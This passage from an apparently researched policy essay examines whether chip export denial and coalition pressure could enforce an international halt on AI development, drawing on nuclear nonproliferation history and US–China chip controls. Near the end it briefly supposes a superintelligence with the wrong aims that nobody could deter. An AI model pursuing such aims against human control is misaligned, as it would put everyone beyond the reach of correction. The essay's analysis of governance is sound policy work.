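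India could do without imported reactors for decades because nuclear power supplied only about 3 percent of its electricity. A government whose hospitals and businesses relied on AI would have more to lose from being cut off, which would give suppliers more leverage. But the suppliers would lose more too. Nvidia put the cost of a single American restriction in 2025 at $5.5 billion, according to ITIF (2025), a Washington technology think tank. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing AI, which would reduce the loss but also the pressure to join.

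Denial looks weakest when judged by how long an AI halt would need to last. American officials spent three years on a campaign that may have slowed Pakistan's enrichment by two years. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the danger substantially but might still be too short for researchers to learn how to make a superintelligence safe. A two-year delay that would count as a modest success against a nuclear weapons program would therefore be close to a failure for an AI halt.

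### What if a holdout has 1/27 of the chips it needs?

Suppose that when a halt begins, a holdout has 1/27 of the chips needed to train a dangerous AI model. If the computing needed keeps falling threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the holdout will have a ninth of what it needs after one year, a third after two years and all of it after three, even if it gets no new chips.

If the members of the halt also restrict research, the holdout must make most of that progress itself. The table is based on the assumption that this halves the pace, so the computing needed falls threefold every two years instead of every year. It also shows what happens if the holdout makes or smuggles more chips. Only the threefold annual rate comes from research, and the other numbers are invented.

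| Progress in methods | Holdout's chips | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold every year | No increase | 3.0 |
| Threefold every year | Up 50 percent a year | 2.2 |
| Threefold every two years | No increase | 6.0 |
| Threefold every two years | Up 50 percent a year | 3.5 |
| None | No increase | Never |
| None | Up 50 percent a year | 8.1 |

Restricting research doubles the delay if the holdout can't add chips. It also makes each withheld chip add more delay. If the coalition cut the holdout's supply by another two-thirds, the delay would grow by one year at the old pace of research and by two at the slower pace.

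Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A single advance of that size at the start of the halt would shorten the six-year delay to less than two and a half years. The "never" in the table also depends on the holdout keeping to a normal training schedule. If the model usually takes three months to train, the holdout could in principle train it on its few chips for almost seven years instead.

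### A middle power facing the United States and China

A middle power that imports its AI chips would be in a very different position from North Korea. If the United States and China were both enforcing the halt, neither would supply the country if the other refused. The country would probably depend on both for trade in general, and it would have little advanced AI work to abandon. South Korea gave in to pressure over its nuclear program under similar conditions in the 1970s.

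A middle power coerced into a halt would also have less reason to persist than these four states had. Nuclear rivals did much to push governments into starting weapons programs, but if the halt holds, the middle power will have no rival building superintelligence. It might resent the agreement, but resentment alone did little to start any of the four nuclear programs.

The bigger risk is that the coalition breaks up, as the one behind the UN sanctions on North Korea did within 16 years. A halt might need the United States and China to stay united for decades.

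In early December 2026 there was no such coalition. Presidents Trump and Xi had met three times that year. In May they discussed AI in Beijing but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September their officials agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security, though *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mistrust as a major obstacle. The presidents then agreed to set up a safety channel (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), but their Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

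Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how this will work.

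None of these steps limits AI development. Scher and colleagues suggest building up to a halt in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. A channel for reporting incidents could be an early stage, but it could equally serve two countries that intend to keep racing and want to avoid accidents.

### China facing an American-led coalition

If China stayed out of the halt, most of the conditions that helped in the 1970s would be missing. China makes its own AI chips, trades with nearly every country and already trains some of the world's best models. It also has nuclear weapons, so a threat to bomb its data centres would be far less believable than the threat to Iran was.

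There is already some evidence of how China responds to denial. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. American officials wanted to stay ahead of China, not to stop AI development everywhere, but a halt would use the same method.

The denial of chips to China has been patchy, as the early nuclear controls were. Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed within the rules. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked one of these, the H20, according to testimony published by the Hudson Institute. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. But Stan reported that, as of September, chips licensed for sale to China were still not shipping.

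Some Chinese companies have also rented American chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, which the rules on physical exports did not cover. Investigators suspect a Singapore company, Megaspeed, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. On 16 November 2026 the United States restricted remote access and began requiring foreign data centres to identify their users from countries such as China and Russia, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

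### Did the controls spur China's chip industry?

ITIF argued in 2025 that export controls had accelerated China's efforts to close the gap. China has responded to the controls with an all-out effort to end its dependence on foreign chips, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. The government's third national chip fund, set up in May 2024, had 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), 69 percent more than the second fund of 2019.

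But China set up its first chip fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, and the second was already 47 percent larger than the first. Like India, China had chosen self-reliance before its suppliers cut it off. The controls probably led it to spend more, though the fund is only part of what China spends on chips.

Amir's main example of backfire is that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, was producing 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone within a year of the tightened controls of October 2022. But SMIC had already shipped 7-nanometre chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022, three months before those controls. The controls therefore can't have started that work, though earlier American restrictions on Huawei and SMIC may have encouraged it.

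Sales growth is better evidence of indigenization. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Tom's Hardware also reported that Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is collapsing, and customers that might have bought American chips are instead funding improvements to Chinese ones.

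The argument that the controls still hold China back depends on how little computing power these chips provide. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of that power, measured as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total rated performance.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of 2026 chips, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |

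Huawei's 2026 output is thus less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. A Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) analysis that favours keeping the controls also put the share at 4 percent, even on the generous assumption that Huawei would make two million chips. It expected the share to fall to 2 percent in 2027. Huawei's most powerful chip does arithmetic at about half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

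Some of Huawei's growth also depends on foreign parts. Its leading chip of 2025 contained processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. AI chips need a fast, stacked kind of memory, and Huawei stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it in late 2024, shortly before American controls on it took effect. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of that year's 1.5 million Huawei chips use Chinese-made memory of this kind. As with Iran's centrifuges, the machines are lower in quality, and the country less self-sufficient, than their number suggests.

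Forecasts of Huawei's AI chip output depend on which component they examine. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated in 2025 that SMIC could make tens of millions of processors a year for Huawei if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. But the processors are little use without memory. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made stacked memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China supplied that year, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

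Both sides are therefore partly right. China is trying harder and making more of its own chips, but the controls have made progress "far harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei, in Epoch AI's words. In the formula used for the nuclear programs, China's effort has risen but its productivity has fallen by more.

That could change if Chinese engineers learn enough. Epoch AI describes a possible cycle in which Chinese AI companies, short of American chips, run more of their work on Huawei's chips and help Huawei fix its software. So far the cycle has barely begun. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's.

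### Why are Chinese models only months behind?

China's AI models are much closer to America's than its chips are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models whose weights are public with the best closed models on sale. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that an American model had first reached 93 days earlier. Chinese open models have also been catching up sooner. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release.

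The gap may be wider, because American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Another 2026 estimate, which Finke uses, puts the gap at about seven months. Still, neither figure is evidence that four years of chip controls have put Chinese models years behind.

Huawei's share of less than 4 percent is close to the 1/27 in the earlier example, which would imply a gap of about three years if a country's models depended only on its own chip output. The real gap is much smaller, partly because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that they bought legally, smuggled or rented abroad. They can also learn from research published elsewhere and from one another's open models.

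A third reason, and the most important for a halt, is that training a leading model takes only tens of thousands of chips, a small part of what either country has. A country with a tenth of its rival's chips may serve far fewer customers and run fewer experiments, but it can still train a leading model if it puts enough chips into one project. Huawei's 2026 output could in theory carry out almost 7,000 training runs at once, each at the limit in MIRI's draft. Controls that hold China to 4 percent of Nvidia's output may be valuable in a race, but they fall far short of enforcing a halt.

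In *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), CSIS similarly judged that the controls could still help the United States stay ahead, but could "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts.

The three-month lag is also weak evidence of how fast China would move alone. If American companies stopped, Chinese ones might catch up within months, but they would then have no leader to learn from. Nobody has tested that situation, and the chip controls are not a substitute for such a test.

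### Designing a halt with the nuclear record in mind

The refusals that worked in the 1970s mostly came before governments had much to lose by stopping. An AI halt would likewise work better if it began before more countries stockpiled chips. New export bans should also come with little warning, since Huawei used the last months of 2024 to stockpile memory. Waiting also gives every potential holdout a better starting point with each new open model.

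Suppliers have to unite in withholding the item that the holdout finds hardest to replace. For China in 2026 that is memory chips, which makes South Korea as important as Taiwan or the Netherlands. Countries that chips pass through also matter. The new American rule adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Some US senators want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

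A supplier must also be willing to enforce its own rules, as the American waivers for Pakistan showed. In November 2026 Bessent complained that the US Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Tang reported that Trump suggested the Commerce Secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. A government enforcing a halt for decades would often want something else from a holdout, so the agreement should make waivers difficult to grant. Miller's finding that sanctions became more credible once Congress wrote them into law supports this.

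The offer to holdouts could avoid India's complaint of nuclear apartheid, because a halt would limit AI training in the United States and China too. That advantage disappears if the United States withholds chips from China and keeps developing AI itself. Chinese leaders would then have good reason to see the denial as an attempt to win the AI race, and to try harder to develop AI themselves.

Members would also have to keep their promises better than the United States and its partners did with North Korea and Iran. Permitting trade doesn't guarantee that it happens, as with the licensed chips that weren't reaching China in September 2026.

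A holdout needs to know how it can end the pressure. The American law used against India and Pakistan in 1998 did not spell this out. An AI agreement could set out in advance what a holdout must do and what it would get in return. For example, a country could regain access to AI services once it declares its chips, and be allowed to buy new chips once inspectors have checked the declared ones. Letting the country keep, under inspection, any chips it had smuggled or made in the meantime would encourage it to declare them, but it would also show other governments that they could build up a stock first and join later.

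An AI halt agreement also needs clear rules for withdrawal. Finke notes that the United Nations doesn't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate, but the inspectors have not returned.

Even a halt that met all these conditions might not survive one failure. Other countries could live with Pakistan's and North Korea's bombs because they could deter both governments from using them. If MIRI's researchers are right, nobody could deter a superintelligence with the wrong aims.

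Supporters of a halt can reply that denial only has to slow a holdout long enough for others to notice and take other action. In the example above, restricting research gives them six years instead of three. That could be enough against a middle power, because a united coalition would have many ways to add pressure. The coalition would still have to monitor the holdout, and an attack can leave inspectors knowing less than before, as it did in Iran.

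Against China, extra time is worth less because there may be no acceptable next step. No coalition could bomb Chinese data centres without risking nuclear war, and China can already make enough chips to train a leading model. A lasting halt would therefore need China's consent. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A mistaken report about a rival's project could then end a halt even if no holdout were close to superintelligence.
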